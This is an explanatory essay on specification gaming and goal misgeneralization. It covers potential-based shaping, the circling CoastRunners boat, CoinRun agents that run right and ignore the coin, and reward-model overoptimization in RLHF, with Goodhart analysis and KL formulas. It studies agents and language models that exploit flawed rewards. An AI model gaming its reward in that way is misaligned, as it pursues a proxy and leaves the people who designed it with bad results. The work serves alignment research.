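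Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides explain, traced well-known faults of this sort to shaping rewards that lack a particular form. In that form, each state s has a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might stand for how far along the course the boat is. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

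where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is simply the change in potential. Around a loop through three positions, the total is

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₂)] = 0.

Over a loop of any length, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. In Klassen's example, a move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now loses 3, so the round trip has a total reward of −2, as it did before the bonus was added. If a boat received its guidance in this form, circling the lagoon would earn it nothing extra, however well it timed its turns.

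With discounting, the shaping rewards around a loop of L moves sum to (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀), which is usually small but not zero. The sum is slightly positive when the potential is negative, as it is when designers define it as minus the distance to the goal. Bahrpeyma therefore warns against saying that a loop generates no shaping reward. Over a whole run from a given start, however, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, provided that the potential is bounded and is zero wherever a run can end. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that this kind of shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount and so preserves their order. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the shaped and unshaped rewards are an unhackable pair.

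*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) compared the two kinds of bonus directly. Agents had to reach the far corner of a small grid through a gap in a wall or in a line of lava. One group received a bonus whenever a move reduced the straight-line distance to the goal, with no deduction for moving away. These agents failed to learn the task in all 20 runs, and after training they looped in almost every test. A second group received the same distance information in potential-based form and reached the goal in 97% of final tests with the wall and 61% with the lava. This avoided the first group's failure but was no improvement on giving no bonus at all, which led to success rates of 100% and 76%.

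It didn't eliminate loops either. In one variant, with a potential based on the shortest open path and a narrower field of view, 3 of 10 runs got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the small positive rewards that discounting leaves behind, which add up over a long episode. They shifted the potential so that idling gave a small negative reward instead, but 2 of 10 runs still failed, so the cause remains unknown. These loops look like the boat's but call for a different diagnosis. The boat had learned its task very well. These agents were supposed to maximize the discounted total reward, and they had failed to learn that task, since reaching the goal still scored higher than looping.

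Potential-based shaping could have stopped the boat in CoastRunners from circling. Ng and colleagues showed how to build potentials from subgoals, and Klassen's slides give an example in which an agent must collect numbered flags in order and the potential rises with each flag. A designer could treat the boat's targets like flags. The potential would count how many different targets the boat had hit, so hitting a reappeared target would add nothing. It would drop to zero at the end of the race, which would take back the accumulated bonus. Awarding points for each target only once, without taking them back, is simpler and would also stop the circling. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus can change which route is best, so a target worth enough points might still draw the boat off course.

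Whether potential-based shaping would fix the boat's behavior depends on which account is right. This kind of shaping preserves the best policy of the underlying task reward, so it helps only if that reward already favors finishing the race. If DeepMind's description is accurate, putting the target bonus into potential form would restore racing as the best policy. If OpenAI's is accurate, doing the same to the points would give every policy the same total, so the reward would favor neither circling nor finishing. The designers would have to add a reward for finishing before the form of the shaping mattered.

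### Who generalized badly?

In OpenAI's example, the researchers, rather than the boat's AI, made a faulty generalization. They expected the score to reflect finishing the race, probably because of their experience with other racing games, although OpenAI does not give a reason in its post. Someone could therefore argue that the boat illustrates misgeneralization, because a belief that held in familiar games failed in a new one.

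This reading is too broad because it fits almost every badly chosen reward. Designers rarely pick a proxy they expect to fail, so most cases of specification gaming involve someone who trusted a measure beyond the cases where it worked. Goal misgeneralization applies to a system trained with correct feedback. The boat received bad feedback and did what that feedback rewarded, in the game it trained on. The designers' mistake explains why the reward was wrong, but the fix is still to change the reward.

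The reading would fit better if a machine had made the designers' mistake. OpenAI's third proposal, inferring a reward function from many games, carries this risk. The post describes a hypothetical agent that trains on racing games where leaving the road brings a small penalty, and then wrongly concludes that leaving the road hardly matters in a setting with higher stakes. If such a system had inferred from other games that the goal of racing is to score points, it would have misgeneralized, but the boat trained on its output would still be gaming a bad reward.

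A small change would turn the boat into a case of goal misgeneralization. Suppose the designers reward only a quick finish, and on every training track the targets happen to lie along the fastest line. "Finish quickly" and "steer for the next target" then lead to the same runs in training, and the network may learn either. The designers then test it on a track with a lagoon and three reappearing targets. If the boat turns in and circles, a recording would look just like OpenAI's, but the behaviour would earn nothing under the design objective. The feedback in training was correct, the boat still steers skilfully, and the promising repair is to train on tracks where the targets lie away from the fastest line.

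A mixed version is harder to classify. The designers keep the game's points as the reward but train only on tracks where targets never reappear and all lie on the way to the finish. The boat races well in training, then circles when it first meets a lagoon where targets reappear. This is a specification problem if judged by the design objective, since circling scores high on it. It is misgeneralization if judged by the training feedback, because the boat earned points only while racing. Under either label, the designers would have to change the reward before adding lagoon tracks to the training. Otherwise the boat would earn points for circling, which would make the problem worse.

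## The CoinRun agent that ignores the coin

Langosco and colleagues built a real case with the same structure as the imaginary redesigned boat race, in which a boat trains on a correct reward but learns to steer for targets. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode.

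In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, with only the screen image as input, and learned to reach the coin reliably. For the test, the researchers put the coin at a random reachable spot in each level. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

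### How completely does it ignore the coin?

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agent touched the visible coin somewhat more often than that, so it may be weakly attracted to coins.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged the results of ten training runs. The agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

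In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained agent with a cruder baseline, a policy that picks at random among three rightward moves. The random policy collected the coin in 55.50% of test levels, and the trained agent collected it in 59.13%. They think the trained agent's small lead may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

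When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed far fewer coins in the test, and randomizing more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues instead spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of every training level, and the resulting agents collected coins anywhere in a level.

### Moving right or reaching the end?

People often describe the CoinRun agent as trying to reach the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "move right" describe it equally well, because all three goals lead to the same runs. Langosco and colleagues ran two experiments to find out more precisely what the agent had learned.

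The agent's network has two parts. The *actor* chooses the moves. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses these estimates to improve the actor. In the test, the critic does not affect what the agent does.

The researchers gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic had learned to assign high value to the end of the level, where the coin was during training.

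To test the actor, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there, or come back after passing through. The actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so the actor moved past the spot the critic rated highest. They call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

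"Chases the level's end" is therefore the looser description. It covers both the critic's preference for a place and the actor's preference for a direction, but only the preference for a direction predicts that the agent will go through the wall. The experiment doesn't rule out every version of the looser description, since someone could argue that a level without a solid wall ends further to the right. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post about these experiments, points to a sharper test using levels that don't end at the right-hand edge. If the end were on the left, an agent that had learned to move right would go the wrong way.

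The post also offers a guess about why training produced such a goal. A simple goal presumably fixes fewer of a network's adjustable numbers than a complicated one, which leaves more solutions for training to find. In a space of three numbers, fixing one leaves a surface of solutions and fixing two leaves only a line, so a search is more likely to hit the surface. Langosco and colleagues similarly expect agents to learn proxies that depend on simpler features than the intended goal. A reader replied to the post that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than the number of solutions.

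### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in mazes. They trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

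In another maze experiment, the agent trained to reach a yellow line placed at random, so it couldn't rely on location. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time.

This is a weaker example than CoinRun. A reward for reaching a yellow line doesn't determine what a yellow gem or a red line is worth, so the agent's choice is wrong only if the designers meant lines of any colour. Langosco and colleagues likewise call the choice goal misgeneralization if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems".

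Later work casts doubt on the usual summary of this result, that the agent prefers colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the screen image is shrunk before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained more than 1,000 agents in it.

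Most of the agents trained on a yellow line still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem. This seems to result from how computers store colour. Images have separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. Which one it uses depends on the random numbers at the start of training. An agent that relies on the green channel will respond to a green line, which looks to a human observer like a preference for shape. The channel explains only part of the variation between agents, and a few behaved in ways that no other agent did.

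So even a careful description of the behavioural objective can use concepts that the agent lacks. Predicting what the agent will do in new situations depends on getting this description exactly right, but diagnosing goal misgeneralization requires only showing that the agent competently pursues something other than the intended goal.

Brown and Young suggest that such predictions are possible. In their mazes, shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour, which they attribute to the type of network. Goals learned early in training also persisted after the agents trained on a different object, which fits the suggestion that order matters. A model with only ten variables for each agent predicted many of the agents' preferences from their training history. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one set of starting numbers, so their results do not show how much an agent's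 preferences would change if they retrained it with a different set.

In Langosco and colleagues' last environment, an agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Opening a chest uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was carrying.

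### The five questions applied to the runner

The reward for touching the coin has a clear meaning wherever the coin is. The goal of moving right also applies to every test level. The training feedback was correct by the usual standard, because the agent received the reward of 10 only when it touched a coin.

In the test, the agent scored low on the design objective. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues do not formally define low reward, though they do define goal-directed behaviour. An agent that collects the coin in 59% of levels earns an average of 5.9 out of 10. To judge whether that is low, we can compare it with the score of an agent that cannot see coins. The CoinRun agent does little or no better than such an agent, so its score gives almost no evidence that it pursues the coin.

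Competence is harder to judge because Langosco and colleagues applied their agent-or-device formula only to scripted paths on a grid, not to CoinRun. In the table, A and D are again a path's probabilities under the agent and device descriptions, so a smaller number in the middle columns means that description explains the path better.

| Scripted path | −log A | −log D | Probability of an agent |
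|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The path to the old position is about eight million times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. The margin is so large partly because the devices in this calculation could react only to the type of cell directly in front of them, which makes it very hard for them to steer to a distant cell from many different starting points.

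In CoinRun, by contrast, "keep right, and jump if something is in the way" is a short rule that depends mostly on what lies ahead, so the agent might count as a device under the calculation, as the one in the ten-cell corridor did. The argument that the CoinRun agent has a goal is therefore informal. The agent gets through unfamiliar levels with moving enemies, which probably takes more than a few fixed reactions.

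Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that the agent could quickly learn to pursue the intended goal. Armstrong and colleagues provide some evidence that their agent could. It explored 50 test levels without receiving any reward. A proprietary algorithm then compared what the agent saw with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

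A person only had to choose between them. The agent then trained on the coin version for 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million for the standard agent. Afterwards it collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels and would turn back for a coin it had passed. This suggests that the agent already had most of the necessary skill before this training, though its performance was well short of perfect.

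Varying the coin's position fixed the problem without changing the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that the 2% figure from CoinRun does not carry over to other environments. In their version of the cheese maze, ordinary training kept producing agents that went to the corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough to stop agents from going to the dish instead of the cheese.

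Their regret-based methods, which concentrate training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short, needed only 1% in the cheese maze. But in a version of the keys and chests game, one such method did worse than ordinary training. It estimated the best possible score for a level from the agent's best score there so far, and this estimate was often too low in levels with few chests because agents rarely did well in them by chance. When the researchers supplied the true best possible score, the method succeeded even if only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals.

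These results support the diagnosis of goal misgeneralization, because the reward stayed the same throughout. But a designer who includes a few unusual levels in training cannot assume that they are enough to prevent it, and the number needed depends on the environment and the training method.

### Were the training levels a bad specification?

The designers chose the training levels as well as the reward. One could argue that the two together form the specification, and that it was faulty because nothing in it separated the coin from the right-hand end. On this view, CoinRun is the same kind of failure as the racing boat.

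The facts behind this argument are correct, and they explain why changing the levels works. Shah and colleagues accept part of it, since they call the feedback in such cases underspecified. But they distinguish underspecified feedback from incorrect feedback. In the CoinRun training levels, an agent that looked for the coin and an agent that ran right would both earn 10, so more training on those levels would not have favoured either goal. The boat's reward, by contrast, favoured the wrong behaviour.

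The experiment with coins in the last fifth of each level also counts against treating the levels as the specification. Those levels never distinguished "get the coin" from "get the coin if it is in the last fifth of the level", so they would have been a poor specification. Yet the agents collected coins anywhere in the level. The levels limited which goals the agents could learn, and the inductive biases of the network and training method determined which of those goals they did learn, which in this case was the one the designers intended.

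### A Goodhart effect one level down?

On another reading, the reward was correct, but the agent used moving right as a proxy for it, and the proxy stopped working. This looks like a Goodhart effect between the reward and the learned goal, rather than between what designers want and the reward they use as a proxy for it.

Langosco and colleagues call moving right a proxy, and the comparison with Goodhart effects is partly right, since moving right and getting the coin were perfectly correlated in training but not in the test. However, for Manheim and Garrabrant, a Goodhart effect occurs only if optimization causes the correlation to collapse. In CoinRun, the researchers caused the collapse by moving the coin. If they had left it in place, the agent would have collected it every time, however strongly it pursued the right-hand end.

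The permeable wall also tests whether the actor was exploiting errors in the critic. If it had been, it should have stayed just before the wall, where the critic's estimate was highest. It walked away instead, so it was not exploiting the critic's errors either. Langosco and colleagues treat the mismatch between actor and critic as a further example of goal misgeneralization.

Keys and chests is a better candidate for the Goodhart label. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version, a typical training level has 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key opens a chest. A test level has 10 keys and 3 chests, so any key after the third is worthless. An agent that maximizes keys pushes its proxy into a range where it no longer tracks the reward, as in an extremal Goodhart effect. But the agent can reach this range only because the researchers added keys. A training level has no fourth key to collect.

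CoinRun could still turn out to involve a Goodhart effect. Training selects networks for their reward on the training levels, which the designers treat as a sign of how well the agent will collect coins in general. They could test the agent on levels with randomly placed coins throughout training. If its score there first rose and then fell while the training reward kept rising, optimization would have made the training reward a worse guide to how well the agent collects coins in general. A test score that is merely lower than the training score, as Langosco and colleagues report for keys and chests, doesn't show this.

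### A missing concept is not an ontological crisis

The remaining readings concern what the agent has learned about coins. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tests CoinRun agents that can ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help consistently improved their results. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested this state did not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent would not recognize a coin in an odd place as unfamiliar.

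The agent may never have learned to represent the coin, because the coin was always next to the end wall in training and a network that recognized the wall would gain nothing by also recognizing the coin. The critic's insensitivity to the coin fits this explanation. But Langosco and colleagues also mapped which parts of the image influenced the critic, and the maps occasionally highlighted the coin, though less than the end wall. Because of this, and because different training runs may produce different agents, the evidence for a missing representation is good but not conclusive.

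Goal misgeneralization can occur without a missing representation, however. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five area at the upper right. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it often went to the cheese, especially when the cheese was close.

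They found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. They could often send the agent to a location they chose by changing a single number in one channel. The agent represented the cheese and used that information, yet it still sometimes went past the cheese. Unlike the CoinRun agent, it had to find its target within an area during training, which may be why it learned to track the cheese.

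These differences matter for the repair, because an agent that doesn't represent the coin has to learn to recognize it, while one that does may only need to give it more weight. Inspecting an agent can sometimes reveal the problem before any test does. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent (2026)* describes agents whose policies are decision trees, which people can read directly and much more easily than a large neural network. In a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner, a reader could tell from the tree whether the agent had learned to find the goal or only the corner.

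If the CoinRun agent has no representation of the coin, then coins are literally missing from its ontology. Armstrong and colleagues come close to an ontological diagnosis when they connect CoinRun with *model splintering*, in which conditions change so much that once-valid concepts no longer apply. "The coin" and "the right-hand end" referred to the same place in training but not in the test.

An ontological crisis requires a change of world model, like the one de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent goes through. The CoinRun agent's network stayed the same after training, so the agent did not adopt a new world model during the test, when only the environment changed. Its goal also kept its meaning, since there was always a direction in which to run.

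The two problems also need different fixes. De Blanc's agent needs a translation of its old goal, but translation wouldn't fix the CoinRun agent because it never had a goal about coins. If someone gave it a richer world model that included coins, its faithfully translated goal would still be to move right.

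## Language models optimized too hard against a reward model

The designers of CoinRun could write their reward as a rule, but nobody can write such a rule for a good answer to a question. Developers of language models therefore often rely on a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that language models trained this way often end up writing nonsense unless there is a penalty for drifting from the original model.

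### A large reward model in place of people

Tracking this decline with human judges would be expensive because it would take so many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. For each pair of answers, the answer with the higher gold score was labelled the better one. They generated 100,000 of these comparisons and held back a tenth for checking. They used the labels to train smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for its answers.

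They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, they had the language model generate n answers to a prompt and kept the one the proxy scored highest, which left the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model with the proxy's score as the reward.

With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Nobody recorded such a curve for the racing boat. Larger proxies led to better gold scores. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from the optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same point.

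To say where that point is, one needs a measure of how far optimization has moved the policy. Gao and colleagues use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the initial policy π₀ to the optimized policy π:

KL = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Each term compares how likely an answer is now with how likely it was before, and the sum averages the logarithms of these ratios over the answers that the new policy gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. A policy that has not changed has a KL of 0. One that drops half of its former answers, by probability, and makes all the others twice as likely has a KL of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Because KL grows roughly as the square of a small change, the researchers work with its square root, d.

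For best-of-n sampling, they calculate KL directly from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, so sixty times as many samples add only about 4 nats. Reinforcement learning reaches the same gold score only at a much higher KL. KL is therefore useful for comparing amounts of optimization only within one method.

### Where the gold score peaks

Let R be the average gold score, with the initial policy at zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their curves well:

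best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Roughly, a is the initial rate of improvement and b is how fast that rate falls. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The researchers found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theory. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000, which is a fairly demanding test. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

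The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a gold score of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gold score of b times that distance. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the peak distance, and reinforcement learning does so at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance.

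Suppose that a = 0.6 and b = 0.12 for best-of-n. These values are invented, and the gold scores are in standard deviations.

| Samples (n) | KL in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.70 |

The gold score peaks at 0.75 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. To lose the whole gain, the developers would have to reach d = 5, or 25 nats, which would take some 200 billion samples per prompt. With a proxy like this, best-of-n would waste a lot of computing time long before it did any harm. Reinforcement learning lacks this practical limit because its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

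Developers usually limit how far training moves a model from its starting point by penalizing KL divergence in the reward. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so it helped the gold score no more than stopping training early would have. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

### Noise alone cannot explain the fall

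The measurements establish a Goodhart effect: the proxy was a good guide to the gold score until somebody optimized it hard. To find out which of Manheim and Garrabrant's four types it belongs to, Gao and colleagues begin with the regressional type. Suppose the proxy score X̂ is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Then the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score x is

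E[X | X̂ = x] = E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction at the end is the share of any rise in the proxy score that is real. It was one half in the earlier applicant example, where error and true value had the same spread, and it is one tenth if the noise has nine times the variance of the gold score. Because the fraction is always positive, this kind of noise alone could not have made the gold score fall. The fall must have come from another kind of noise or another type of Goodhart effect.

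Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal type. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may learn that longer is better, and optimization then pushes the policy to lengths at which this is no longer true. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. They think the coefficient b mostly reflects the extremal effect, and the regressional effect shows in a, which is smaller than the corresponding slope of the proxy score.

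This is an interpretation, since no experiment in the paper separates the two effects. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader doubted that Goodhart effects would divide neatly between the terms of a formula. Gao, who posts there as leogao, replied that some of the regressional effect can be separated cleanly but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

The term "extremal" also needs qualifying for best-of-n. The proxies learned from answers written by the same language model that best-of-n samples from. The winner among 60,000 answers is therefore of a kind that was very rare in the training data, rather than outside its range in the way that the lagoon was outside ordinary racing.

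The interpretation does lead to a prediction. Suppose the developers split the training into k rounds, collect fresh labels and train a new proxy for each round, and move a distance of d/k each time. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold score is

k · (d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

The extra b·d·log k comes from the b term alone, so fresh labels should reduce the extremal effect and leave the regressional effect unchanged. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later simulated such rounds, again with a gold reward model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Some levelling off follows from the formula, because log k grows more slowly as k increases, and Gao and colleagues also expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

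### Which errors does optimization punish?

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the fall theoretically in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They model the proxy as true value plus error and ask when a KL penalty is enough to ensure a good outcome. The answer depends on how rare extreme errors are. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

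Suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy could give answers with errors above t a total probability of 1/t and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by about 1 or more, since it gains at least t with probability 1/t. The KL divergence would be about (1/t)·log(t²), which is 0.014 nats for t = 1,000 and approaches zero as t grows. If the error instead exceeds t with probability e^(−t), the same shift has a KL divergence of about 1 − (log t)/t, which approaches 1 nat as t grows.

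Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the initial model, yet be no better than that model. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, true value grows without limit as developers relax the KL penalty.

They then tested two openly available reward models. The scores for text written by a language model looked roughly normal and so light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have diverged from the original model by about 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 in reward. Gao and colleagues therefore probably did not observe the catastrophic case, unless OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than these.

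But if the errors were light-tailed and independent of true value, the gold score should not have fallen. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors depend on true value, presumably because the answers a proxy overrates most have features that people dislike. This is compatible with the extremal explanation, since an extremely long answer is both overrated and bad.

Dependence between the proxy's error and the true value can also do damage without making the policy's answers unusual. In one of the paper's examples, true value has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except for answers within one standard deviation of the average, where it has random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The very highest scores then go to mediocre answers with lucky errors, so the true value levels off at a low level as selection gets harder. (The paper gives the limiting true value as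 0. It should be 1, because answers at the upper end of the mediocre range need less luck to reach a high score, but the lesson is the same.) If the random errors affected bad answers instead, harder selection would eventually favour bad answers, and the true value would rise and then fall.

### Correct labels and wrong scores

Gao and colleagues' proxies learned from labels that were correct by construction, because the gold model's scores defined the truth. The proxies scored ordinary answers well and unusual ones badly. Failure in a new situation after correct feedback resembles goal misgeneralization, and some of the literature uses similar terms. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that reward models can misgeneralize even from correctly labelled data, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) calls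 this *reward misgeneralization*. The LessWrong post *reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* says the problem can arise even if the true reward signal is perfect, because that signal is too expensive to use throughout training.

The policy trained by reinforcement learning, by contrast, fails through specification gaming rather than misgeneralization. A policy that had misgeneralized would score low on its design objective, as the CoinRun agent did, but an overoptimized policy scores very high on its design objective, which is the proxy's score. Its feedback was also wrong, since it received high rewards for bad answers during training. *Open Problems* accordingly discusses policy misgeneralization under a separate heading.

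One could object that the proxy was only a means and that the design objective is the gold model's labels, since the developers built the whole system from them. The overoptimized policy would then score low on the design objective, competently pursue something else, and come from a process that started with correct feedback. The definitions allow this reading, so the diagnosis depends on what counts as the system and what counts as its objective.

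| System | Objective | Feedback | Result far from the initial policy | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy reward model | Predict the gold model's preferences | Correct | Wrong predictions | Misgeneralization of a predictor |
| The policy trained by reinforcement learning | The proxy's score | Wrong for bad answers that the proxy overrates | High score | Specification gaming, with a Goodhart effect |
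| Language model and proxy together, in best-of-n | The gold model's preferences | Correct | Competent choice of overrated answers | Arguably goal misgeneralization |

In best-of-n sampling, the proxy remains part of the finished system, and no network ever receives a wrong reward. The combined system is good at finding answers that the proxy scores highly, and if n is large enough, it finds ones that the gold model ranks lower. By the feedback test, this is goal misgeneralization. With reinforcement learning, the proxy can be thrown away after training, but the policy has learned from the proxy's wrong rewards, so the label changes. Yet when Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the curves for the two methods looked rather similar. The change of label therefore reflects where we drew the boundary around the system.

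Calling the reward model's own failure *goal* misgeneralization seems less useful. Shah and colleagues' definition is broad enough to allow it if the errors are systematic. For example, a reward model that ranks unusual answers by length behaves as if its task were to rank by length. But a reward model only outputs scores and doesn't act to bring anything about, so the word "goal" adds little to saying that it relies on the wrong feature.

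The word does add something if the reward model is part of an agent that uses it to plan. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers such an agent, with a systematically biased reward model and a separate model that predicts the effects of its actions. Better predictions would make the outcome worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

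Researchers' intuitions are unreliable here. *Pop quiz*, another LessWrong post, describes a scenario and then the same scenario with more information added. In a group of more than ten alignment researchers, most judged the first version to be outer misalignment, and almost all judged the second to be inner misalignment.

In the standard example, a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, and the most informative description is that the reward model misgeneralized and that optimizing against it produced a Goodhart effect. New labels on the language model's latest answers can correct the misgeneralization, and stopping training early can limit the Goodhart effect by keeping the language model away from answers that the reward model scores unreliably.

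Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that models trained this way deteriorate similarly at high KL, often before completing one pass through the data. They remark that reward hacking is not well defined in this setting. Specification gaming is harder to diagnose when the policy has no separate proxy to score well on, and some form of misgeneralization by the policy is the more natural reading.

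### A small average error can hide a large loss

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains why a reward that was accurate in training can still lead to bad behaviour. Optimizing the policy changes which answers the reward model has to score, so checking the model's accuracy before using it is not enough to avoid the problem.

Suppose a language model writes a particular garbled answer once in a million times. The reward model scores every other answer correctly, on a scale from 0 to 10, but gives the garbled one 100 instead of 0. Its average error on the model's answers is 0.0001, too small for an ordinary accuracy check to detect. Yet the policy that maximizes the reward model's score writes the garbled answer every time, so its true score is 0. Light optimization would usually be safe. Best-of-n with 1,000 samples would select the garbled answer for about one prompt in a thousand,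 but with a million samples it would do so for about 63% of prompts.

Only some imperfect proxies fail like this. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* tested pairs of true and proxy rewards in small artificial environments, and in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased. The paper explains this geometrically, treating the achievable behaviours as a solid with flat faces and each reward as a direction in which that reward increases. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, following the proxy's direction at first also raises the true reward. But when the path meets a face, it has to turn and run along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. This is less likely if the two rewards point in nearly the same direction.

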